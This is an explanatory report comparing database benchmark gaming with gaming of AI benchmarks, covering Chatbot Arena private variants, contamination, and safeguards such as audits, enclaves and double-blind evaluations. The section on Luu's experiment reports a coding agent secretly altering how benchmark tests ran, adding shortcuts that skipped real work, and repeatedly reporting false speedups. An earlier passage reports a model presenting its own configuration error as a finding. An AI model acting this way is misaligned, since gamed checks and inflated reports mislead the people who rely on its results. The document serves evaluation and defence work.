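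Where the clause applies, a bank that has compared three databases can't share its results with another bank unless the vendors agree. The losers have little reason to, so the figures that become public tend to come from winners. An Oracle engineer who ran customer trials complained on Structured Data in 2008 that rivals had found a loophole: they couldn't publish their own tests of Oracle, but they could compare timings from a customer's existing system with those from their newest machine. Netezza, for instance, boasted that a 112-processor machine had beaten a 12-processor IBM model, which had been withdrawn from sale more than four years earlier. The engineer wasn't neutral, but he admitted that a well-configured Oracle system could also be at least ten times as fast as a customer's badly configured one.

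Dropping the clause won't make most bake-offs public. Companies gain little by publishing their results, and outsiders can't repeat a test that uses private data.

### A representative trial

The following procedure combines Ebel's method with the advice in Teradata's *Essential Roadmap to Benchmarks/POCs For Executives* (2024):

1. The company writes down its requirements first, including the slowest acceptable response for each kind of work and the budget.
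2. It records a busy but ordinary day, noting how long each query ran, which tables it used and how many queries were running each minute.
3. It chooses 50 to 200 user sessions with the same proportions of short and long queries as that day. These should need about 25 to 75 tables. Whole sessions work better than single queries because one report may use a series of queries that build on each other.
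4. It copies the data and disguises personal details. A customer number has to change to the same new number in every table, and dates have to stay in a possible order. Queries that refer to today's date need a fixed date that fits the copy.
5. It gives every vendor the same data, queries and rules, insists on machines of similar size, and times all the preparation.
6. It runs each query once by itself and checks the number of rows returned.
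7. It runs the mix in 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 80 simultaneous streams, each standing for about ten logged-on users. It then repeats one of these tests while loading and updating data.
8. It tries three to six surprise queries that the vendors haven't seen.
9. It compares the times, the cost per query and the amount of tuning with the original requirements.

Result caching should be off unless the test repeats queries, and changes the data in between, about as often as the company's users do.

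The tests in step 7 should run for a fixed period. If each stream has a fixed list of queries, some streams finish early, the load drops, and the total time mostly depends on the longest query. Doubling the number of streams also makes the results easier to interpret. If one stream uses a quarter of the processor, about four will fill it, and beyond that, doubling the streams should double the response time. A much steeper rise is a sign that the streams are interfering with each other.

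Even a careful trial is based on past work, but companies often buy an analytical database to ask questions they couldn't ask before. Monash also expected usage to shift after the purchase, because people run a query more often once it becomes fast. The surprise queries help a little with this problem and also make it harder for vendors to tune for the test.

Ebel estimates that preparing a fair test takes a couple of weeks. Teradata says getting permission to use the data can add weeks or months, which is one reason to start with the legal questions and keep the number of tables small. Many vendors charge nothing for a trial, but the National Bureau of Standards warned in 1977 that they recover the cost through higher prices. In 1982 GAO recommended discouraging benchmarks for computer equipment purchases worth less than $2 million over the life of the system. Cloud databases have since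 removed the cost of shipping and housing machines, but choosing the queries and preparing the data take as much work as before.

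## Have public AI tests been gamed in the same ways?

AI companies have gamed public tests in some of the ways database vendors did. There is good evidence that AI companies have entered special versions of their models and reported scores selectively. It is much harder to show that a company trained its model on the test questions, because outsiders can't inspect the training data.

The models in these tests are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out longer jobs. An AI benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks and a method of marking the answers. As with the TPC's tests, a high score is good advertising for the developer.

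### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a project at UC Berkeley, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The operators turn the votes into scores that work like chess ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

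That month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the Arena of favouring a few large companies. It analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, and a sample of live contests between January and March 2025 that included models not on the public leaderboard. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 27 private variants in the Arena in March alone, and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten variants and academic laboratories had none. A company could see how each variant scored, publish the best result and withdraw the rest.

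LMArena's operators did not deny this. They said they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release, as they had helped many other companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the system could handle. The operators promised to state this more explicitly and to mark some scores as provisional.

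Eight of the 13 people who made the accusation worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four in the main ranking and said Cohere had submitted them as experiments for the study. Both sides agree that private testing took place, but they disagree about who knew it was possible and how much it raised the scores.

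### Why the best of many scores is too high

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. Suppose that a company enters several copies of one model, whose true score is 1,200, and that each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. About two-thirds of the scores will then fall between 1,190 and 1,210. If the company publishes only the highest, it can expect to publish this:

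| Copies entered | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

The model is the same in every row. A rival with a true score of 1,210 and a single entry would usually rank above a company that entered one copy of this model and below a company that entered 27.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of several scores is exploiting that noise.

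LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the calculation above if the standard error is 5 points instead of 10. LMArena also said the gain disappears as new votes come in after the release.

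New votes only remove the luck, though. If the variants really differ and the company picks the one that Arena voters like best, further votes will confirm its lead. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates for release on the company's internal measures. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, a gap that luck alone would seldom produce. LMArena considers this kind of selection good because it helps companies find their best models. Whether users benefit depends on how closely their needs match Arena voters' tastes.

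Database vendors also chose which results to publish. But a well-tuned database usually runs at about the same speed each time, so they had less to gain from publishing only their best runs.

### A version made for the test

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model jumped to second place on the Arena, which puzzled users because some lower-ranked models seemed better to them. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released.

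Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark as an admission of manipulation. The remark confirms that Meta used special versions, but it does not show that Meta trained any of them on test questions, which would be a separate offence.

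Maverick's Arena version is the nearest AI equivalent of a benchmark special. It was worse than Oracle's discrete transactions in one respect, because Oracle's customers could switch that option on, while Maverick's users did not have the version that voters had ranked.

The evidence against other companies is weaker. A Google model took first place on the Arena on 14 November 2024. An OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and a new Google version regained first place the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that nobody can build and test a new model in a week, so Google must have been trying several at once. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the dates how many versions Google tried or whether it withdrew any poor scores.

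### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training text well. If that text contains a test question and its answer, the model may later reproduce the answer without working it out. AI researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the web, where people discuss benchmark questions.

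Contamination resembles the materialised views that ruined TPC-D, but it is less useful to customers and harder to detect. Stored results help customers who repeat their queries, while memorised benchmark answers are almost useless because hardly anyone asks an AI model those questions outside the benchmark. Rivals could see the extra disks and loading time for a materialised view in the published results. A memorised answer is spread through the model's internal numbers, and the developer may not know it is there.

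Some cases are harder to classify as gaming. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers raise their scores on SWE-Bench, a programming test, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks. This could teach a model habits that work only on the test, or it could make the model better at programming. Buyers faced the same uncertainty about databases whose engineers had spent years working on the 22 queries of TPC-H.

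Contamination raises a low score more than a high one. A model that would otherwise get 5% of the questions right, but has memorised a tenth of the answers, scores 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%, nearly three times its true score. A model that would otherwise get 95% right, and has memorised the same share, rises only to 95.5%. Contamination is therefore most misleading on a new test where models get most of the questions wrong.

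One way to check for gaming is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. A small drop is weak evidence of gaming, because rewording alone can change scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions, then made variants of each by changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture. For the twelve best models, the share of questions answered correctly in all four attempts differed by up to 4.5 percentage points between the originals and the variants, even though the originals were also new.

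In 8% of the wrong answers in the same experiment, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Familiarity lowered the score in these cases, so the figure doesn't show how much leaked questions raise scores elsewhere. Outsiders can't determine that for the leading models without access to the companies' training data.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

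OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. The research group Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to write the problems. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it presented the model's FrontierMath score as groundbreaking. The two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then. They had also agreed that OpenAI would not train its new model on the problems, but according to Branford and Kraft this agreement was only verbal.

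Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They have no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and if it kept its word, the score was sound. The main problem was that nobody else could check. When the TPC defended the old TPC-D scores, it could at least argue that every vendor had known the questions and could prepare for them. That defence fails when one competitor has paid for the test and may have seen problems that the others haven't.

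Later results suggest that OpenAI's mathematical progress is real, whatever one thinks of the 2024 score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, which had no known answers for it to memorise.

Large companies also had privileged access to the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. They also trained versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the experiment didn't measure Arena scores, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment shows that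 a company could tune a model to questions like the Arena's, but not that Google or OpenAI did.

### Right once or right every time

A benchmark can also mislead without any gaming, for example when its answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A more common problem is that the usual score is the share of questions a model gets right on one try, while a business may need the right answer every time.

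Humanity's First Exam measures both. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and they come in 136 families of four similar questions. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, gave 18 models six tries at every question. From the results they calculated the chance that a model would get everything right if it answered all four questions in a family four times, making 16 answers. These are five of the models:

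| Model | At least one of 16 right | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

OpenAI could truthfully advertise GPT-6.2 Astra's result as 100%, 98% or 92%, depending on the scoring rule. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right.

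GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It does much better because it tends to fail the same questions on every try. This helps customers, who can find consistent failures in a trial and work around them. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right on only some tries. Visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers.

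These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Without calculators or other tools, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the team had removed those that fewer than three in four people could solve. The best models beat the average person on a single try. The study didn't test whether a person would get 16 answers in a row right.

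### Staff tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and it has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It marks the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that the model could safely automate the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met this standard in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but on the staff tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points more.

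The previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had shown no such gap. They scored 166 and 164 on the index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and both averaged 65% on the staff tasks in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The later pair was also nearly tied on the index, but their results on the staff tasks were very different.

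This can happen without any gaming. An index averages over different skills, and even in the earlier pair GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering. The index also covers mainly tasks that are easy to mark, whereas the staff tasks call for judgement. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output too tightly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch's style.

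Hong and colleagues stress that work scoring 65% would still go back for revision. Their average slightly understates progress, though, because they removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch's tasks are also only one sample of office work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. A buyer asking which model is better at "real work" would get a different answer from each test, much as database buyers did when every vendor proposed its own kind of trial.

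### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring paid work. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. People compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

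When the index came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The index has 240 projects, so the increase was from 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months.

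Memorised answers can't easily explain such a rise, because a model has to produce a finished design or a working application that human judges find as good as a professional's. Developers may well have trained their models for this kind of project. If so, clients with similar projects benefit too, just as Sybase's customers benefited from the stored procedures that helped the company in the bank tests. Part of the improvement came from the better supporting software that the Center for AI Safety used for its mid-2026 tests.

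The level is still far below what the best-known benchmarks might lead a buyer to expect. GPT-6 Astra's results on several tests show how wide the range is:

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Success in unfamiliar interactive environments | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, fourth tier | Very difficult mathematics problems solved | 98% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | Easy questions answered correctly | 96.8% |
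| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 answers | Families of easy questions answered without any error | 83.4% |
| Epoch's staff tasks, October 2026 | Requirements met | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as by a professional | About 21% |

The percentages measure different things, so the lower ones don't show that the higher ones are inflated. A model can be very good at mathematics and mediocre at animation without anyone having cheated. A freelance project also fails if any part is unacceptable, so the last figure is much harder to raise than the share of separate questions a model gets right.

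## Which of the database safeguards would work for AI tests?

Most of the TPC's safeguards already have a counterpart in AI testing. They work best in tests of how fast a computer runs a given AI model, which closely resemble the TPC's own. Tests of what a model knows or can do are harder to protect.

### Why models are harder to test than databases

The TPC can publish its queries and rely on rules about preparation because a database has to compute the answers, and preparing them in advance leaves traces that rivals can see. An AI test usually needs questions that developers haven't seen, because a language model may have memorised the answers to published ones and outsiders usually can't tell.

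A database release stays the same after the test, so an auditor or a customer can install that version and repeat the run. Many AI models run only on their developers' computers, so once a developer changes or retires one, nobody else can check its old scores.

The TPC's rules also rely on each query having one correct result, which many AI tasks lack. To decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, for example, testers often use another AI model as the judge. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs such a test, cites an estimate that disagreement between judges over individual items accounts for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements.

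### The nearest equivalent of the TPC

At MLCommons, as at the TPC, companies help run the tests that rank their own products. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, its working group on AI risk has included people from Amazon and Anthropic, as well as researchers and civil society groups. MLCommons' two main families of tests are MLPerf, which times computers, and AILuminate, which checks how chatbots respond to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies.

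| | TPC | MLPerf | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Speed and price of a database system | Speed of a computer running a set AI model | How safely a chatbot responds |
| Who runs the test | The vendor | The company entering the result | MLCommons |
| Test material | Public queries | Public datasets | 12,000 public prompts and 12,000 private ones |
| Who judges the output | A fixed rule | A fixed rule | AI models |
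| Price | Part of the result | Not an official measure | Not measured |

The TPC's safeguards fit MLPerf almost unchanged, because both tests ask how fast a system can produce output that a program can check.

### Audits before publication

Rival companies examine an MLPerf result before the public sees it. Under MLPerf's 2024 submission rules, all the companies in a round submit their results and code on the same day, and each must review at least one other entry. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If discussion doesn't settle it, the companies vote. At the TPC, rivals could read a disclosure report only after the vendor had published the result, so ParAccel could advertise its record for about three months.

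MLPerf shares some of the TPC's weaknesses. Companies may vote on objections to their own results, and the deliberations are confidential. A company sees its rivals' scores on the day everyone submits and can still withdraw its own nearly three weeks later, so it can avoid publishing an embarrassing result, much as AI companies could on Chatbot Arena.

MLPerf also has auditors. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) tells them to check that the machine matches its description, download the submitted code and rerun it. The new score should be within 2% of the old one. An audit takes four hours to several days, whereas audits of graph databases usually take months.

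The auditor can also check for stored answers by asking the company to damage the AI model slightly, for instance by removing one of its layers. A system that computes its answers will then get many of them wrong, at about the same speed. If the answers stay correct, the system must be looking them up.

This trick doesn't work when the model itself is being tested, because damaging it would impair both its memory and its reasoning. Some organisations instead run tests of ability themselves, which is stricter than auditing a vendor's run. MLCommons does this for the official AILuminate test. So does the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize Verified* describes the foundation's procedure. Some of the foundation's donors are AI companies, but it publishes their names, and staff with a personal interest in a company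 take no part in decisions about that company. An independent run rules out many kinds of cheating, though it can't show whether a model saw similar questions in training.

### Full disclosure

MLPerf's rules require entrants to submit enough source code to reproduce each result, and anyone can read the code after publication. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes each model's answers, scores, running times and costs for its first two sets of puzzles. For the third, an interactive test, people can replay every move a model made.

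AI developers disclose less about the tests they run themselves. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model gives the exact name of the version tested and the main settings. It also states that the scores come from single attempts unless otherwise noted, averaged over several trials for the smaller benchmarks. This rules out reporting the best of many tries. But a TPC report would also include the test program's code, the tuning settings and an auditor's letter.

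Complete disclosure is risky for an AI test, because published questions soon end up in training data. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that evaluators release data on a representative sample of tasks and hold back the rest. When they can't release any, they can still explain how they ran the test and how they looked for cheating.

Evaluators could also delay disclosure. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose running AI tests like supervised school exams. The organisers would keep the questions secret until the test, run every model in the same sealed environment, and each round replace some of the questions and publish the old ones. Before the test, the question writers would publish a digital fingerprint of their questions and answers. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the text but changes if anyone alters a single character, so outsiders can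 later confirm that the writers didn't change the questions after seeing the results. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar system of commitments recorded on a blockchain.

Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench, which replaces the TPC's few certified auditors with a large group of volunteers whose influence depends on their reputation. Vendors would find it harder to capture the process, but buyers would have to trust the reputation system, and they couldn't examine the questions behind a score until the organisers retired them.

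### Bans on benchmark specials

MLPerf has a stricter ban than the TPC's Clause 0.2, which allows features that have real uses. Under MLPerf's first inference rules (2019), "Benchmark detection is not allowed", meaning that a system must not behave differently when it recognises the test. The rules also forbid storing answers. These bans avoid long arguments about whether a feature is useful, but some useful features get no credit. The auditor can ask a company to show that its software speeds up other AI models too.

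MLPerf also lets a company enter a product that isn't on sale yet as a "preview", but the company must enter it again in a later round, when customers can buy it. If the company doesn't, or the product is slower than promised, MLPerf marks the original result invalid. The TPC had no such follow-up in 2000, when IBM set a record with a system due five months later.

The ARC Prize Foundation's main leaderboard accepts only commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, to discourage companies from entering special versions of their models, as Meta did in Chatbot Arena. The idea is that a company with so many paying customers has to make its model generally useful. But a company with that much revenue could still enter a version its customers don't get. Meta was already one of the world's largest companies when it entered its special version.

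Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a technical solution. It relies on secure enclaves, parts of a computer that encrypt everything inside them so that even the computer's owner can't read it. An enclave can also issue a signed statement of what it is running. The procedure goes like this:

1. The company loads its model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the test.
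2. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the score to the model's fingerprint.
3. Another enclave later loads the model to serve customers. It compares the fingerprints and refuses to run if they differ.
4. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

This would solve the problem of hosted models changing after a test, since any change would give the model a new fingerprint. It would also mean retesting after every update. The prototype was expensive because it had no graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave accounted for only part of the extra cost, since the same kind of processor without one cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version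 with suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

### Renamed queries and unseen questions

A TPC auditor can garble the table names, but this has no exact equivalent for an AI model, because the model may still recognise a reworded question. AI testers therefore prefer entirely new questions.

The ARC Prize Foundation has public puzzles, which anyone can practise on, and "semi-private" ones for official scores. It accepts an outside team's result only if the scores on the two sets are within 3, 10 or 15 percentage points of each other, depending on the version of the test. A large difference may mean the team tuned its system to the public puzzles. The check becomes less useful as models approach a perfect score, because two scores near 100% can't differ by much.

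AILuminate uses secret prompts for official results and has more in reserve. MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gave 26 AI tests a median of 5 out of 100 for longevity, which is roughly how well a test's results stay meaningful over time. AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons has an obvious interest in this comparison, but it admits that AILuminate will also become less useful. In 2026, MLCommons is building a system to retire prompts once they no longer help distinguish between models.

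A company can still prepare for the judge even if it can't see the secret prompts. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe an online practice test that uses the same private judge as the official test. If that judge has a weakness, such as wrongly rating vague replies as safe, a developer could learn to exploit it through the practice test.

### Luu's search engine experiment

In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Dan Luu describes a 2026 experiment on how an AI system behaves when it has a known test to beat. Luu had a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol build a regular-expression engine, a program that finds text matching a pattern, such as every date in a document. The agent worked for a month with almost no supervision. Luu had told it not to overfit, meaning not to tune the program so closely to the test that it does badly on other work.

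The agent measured its progress on rebar, a large public set of speed tests, and its engine ended up 1.4 times as fast as a leading engine for the Rust programming language. Luu then tried the new engine on tests the agent had not been working on, those for the file-searching tool ripgrep. It was about 10 times slower than the Rust engine, excluding cases where it took unreasonably long to finish.

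Luu then told the agent that it would be judged on a held-out set of tests. After further work, the engine was about 2.4 times slower than its rival on those tests, and 4 times slower on the ones Luu thought mattered most.

Just before publishing, Luu found that the original success was false too. The agent had changed how the rebar tests ran, despite instructions to run them normally. With this fixed, the engine was 1.5 times slower than its rival on rebar, instead of 1.4 times faster. A few hours later, the agent reported that the engine was 1.28 times faster. Luu looked again for a minute and found more cheating, including a search that returned the number of matches without reading the text. Fixing these problems left the engine 1.4 times slower. The next morning it was supposedly faster again, this time by a factor of 1.5, and Luu stopped making corrections.

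Luu cautions that all of these figures are more likely than usual to be wrong. The write-up was meant to take about half an hour, and spending a minute or two on each of two tests had turned up an error both times. It is also unclear how much the warning about held-out tests helped, because the agent was also given extra time, and no other agent was given the extra time without the warning.

The false speeds are better evidence than the exact ratios. The held-out tests showed that the engine was slow on unfamiliar work, but not that the agent had altered the rebar tests. Luu discovered the alteration only by checking how the tests ran. A benchmark therefore needs both held-out tests and an audit of the run.

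### Keeping the questions secret

Asking a hosted model a secret question sends the question to the company that owns the model. The ARC Prize Foundation requires companies to agree not to keep its puzzles, but it accepts that some may leak, so it calls the puzzles semi-private. It also releases a new version of the test about once a year.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a stronger method, which Google tried in August 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The research institute AVERI tested the model with private AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, and the testers couldn't see the model. A trial in 2024 had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,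 frontier-class AI model*.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. One side rents a secure enclave from a cloud company. Apart from being able to switch it off, that side gets no special powers.
2. The enclave's chip signs a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Each side checks this against the fingerprint it expects, which anyone can recreate from the public source code.
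3. The company uploads its model and the tester uploads the prompts, both encrypted. No program runs until both sides have approved it.
4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave. Only the overall results come out, and the enclave shuts down.

Each side can hide parts of its program from the other, but the enclave restricts those parts to a list of harmless operations that can't send anything out.

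The testers still had to trust the chip makers, whose lowest layers of software are not open to inspection. Trask and colleagues write that breaking the secrecy would require the cloud company and the chip maker to work together, but in the pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model.

Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 study, put the extra computing work at less than 5%. If that holds for larger models, the extra computing is no longer much of an obstacle. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many.

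Double-blind testing stops a company from learning the questions, but the company could still upload a special version of its model. Schnabl and colleagues' fingerprints would prevent that, so the two methods would work best together.

### Cost beside the score

The ARC Prize Foundation reports the cost of each run at public prices. This avoids the TPC's problem with special discounts and suits services that charge by the token. It also shows when a model gets a high score only by producing enormous amounts of text. Like Gray's original price measure, it leaves out the cost of staff, who may need to spend a lot of time checking the model's work.

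MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* don't let companies present cost comparisons as official. Companies can instead have their systems' electricity use measured. This figure is harder to manipulate than a price because a vendor can't discount it, but a buyer can learn little from it about what the machine costs to buy.

### Penalties

A company that misuses an MLPerf result has three business days to take the claim down. MLCommons can publicise the violation, bar the company from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. The ARC Prize Foundation can remove a score, announce the removal and ban the company permanently. Public exclusion would probably deter a large company more than a fine like the $10,000 one the TPC gave Oracle.

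Like the TPC's penalties, these bind only companies that want an official score or use the test's name. An AI developer that dislikes the rules can avoid them by advertising its results on another benchmark.

Strict rules on publicity can also silence critics. MLPerf allows anyone to publish an unofficial result if they label it "unverified". For AILuminate, MLCommons prohibits publishing any unofficial result. This stops a company from passing off a practice score as an official one, but it also stops an independent researcher from reporting that a chatbot did badly on the public prompts. The DeWitt clause has a similar effect, except that here the owner of the test imposes the restriction. MLPerf's labels also help to distinguish practice scores from official ones, but they restrict critics much less.

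### Trials on the buyer's own work

The bake-off is the easiest database safeguard to use with AI models. A buyer can send the same tasks to several hosted models in an afternoon, without shipping machines or loading data. The vendors don't need to take part, so they lose most of their chances to tune for the trial. A company's private tasks are also unlikely to be in anyone's training data before the company first sends them to a model.

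A developer's forum post, *Benchmark*, gives a small example. Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the developer's reading app used. The developer ran the app's 12 prompts on the old model and two possible replacements, using a difficult paragraph from Melville. The developer read all 36 outputs, and Claude Fable 5 also judged them. With only one output per prompt from each model, the trial couldn't show how consistent the models were, but it tested them on the app's actual work.

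Trials can also contradict the public scores. Luu had seen many people claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was as good as Claude Fable 5, but everyone Luu knew who had used it found it much worse than the leading American models. When one colleague used it to look for security holes in their company's software, it found about a quarter of those that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and no others. These are anecdotes from Luu's acquaintances, but they come from real work.

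The hard part of a buyer's own trial is judging the outputs. In a pilot study for *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, AI judges changed some of their scores once they knew which model had written an answer. A buyer can prevent this by hiding the models' names from both AI and human judges. The buyer also has to repeat the trial whenever a vendor changes its model, whereas a database customer could delay retesting by declining an upgrade.

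### Audits of the tests themselves

A TPC auditor checks whether a vendor ran the test properly. AI tests also need someone to check the questions and the marking, because a model can do the work correctly and still fail if the task is faulty.

Human review often isn't enough to find a test's faults. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, had been checked several times with the help of nine subject experts. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then had AI models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, marking program and software. The models found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's developers confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a particular file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different file. Checking 50 tasks from another benchmark with five AI models cost less than $15.

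Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a similar method on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their AI auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. Removing the suspect tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-Bench, raised the average score by 9.9% and changed the ranking of the models. The faults in that benchmark had made models look worse than they were, the opposite of what gaming does.

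The AI auditor misses some real faults and reports some false ones, so the figure of 25.7% is only a rough estimate. On a test of command-line work, it found 14 of 21 faults that the test's maintainers had fixed independently. Wang and colleagues checked 11 of its other findings by hand, and 8 were fully correct.

Errors in an audit can be almost invisible to its readers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own attempt to check five safety tests on two small models. They had made minor changes to the questions, such as relabelling the answer choices, to see whether the scores changed. For two of the tests, the scoring program never received the relabelled versions, so it marked the same questions twice and any stability it reported would have been meaningless. In another case, a program that extracted a model's answers could read only 44% of them and counted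 the rest as wrong.

Li and colleagues introduced one of the errors themselves while repairing another. None of their ten combinations of test and model passed all six checks, but none could have, because they had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. This small case study can't show how common such errors are. They caught the repair error only by looking at the detailed scores behind their results, so readers who see only an auditor's conclusions would have little chance of spotting such an error. An auditor should have to disclose its code and raw results, much as the TPC requires of vendors.
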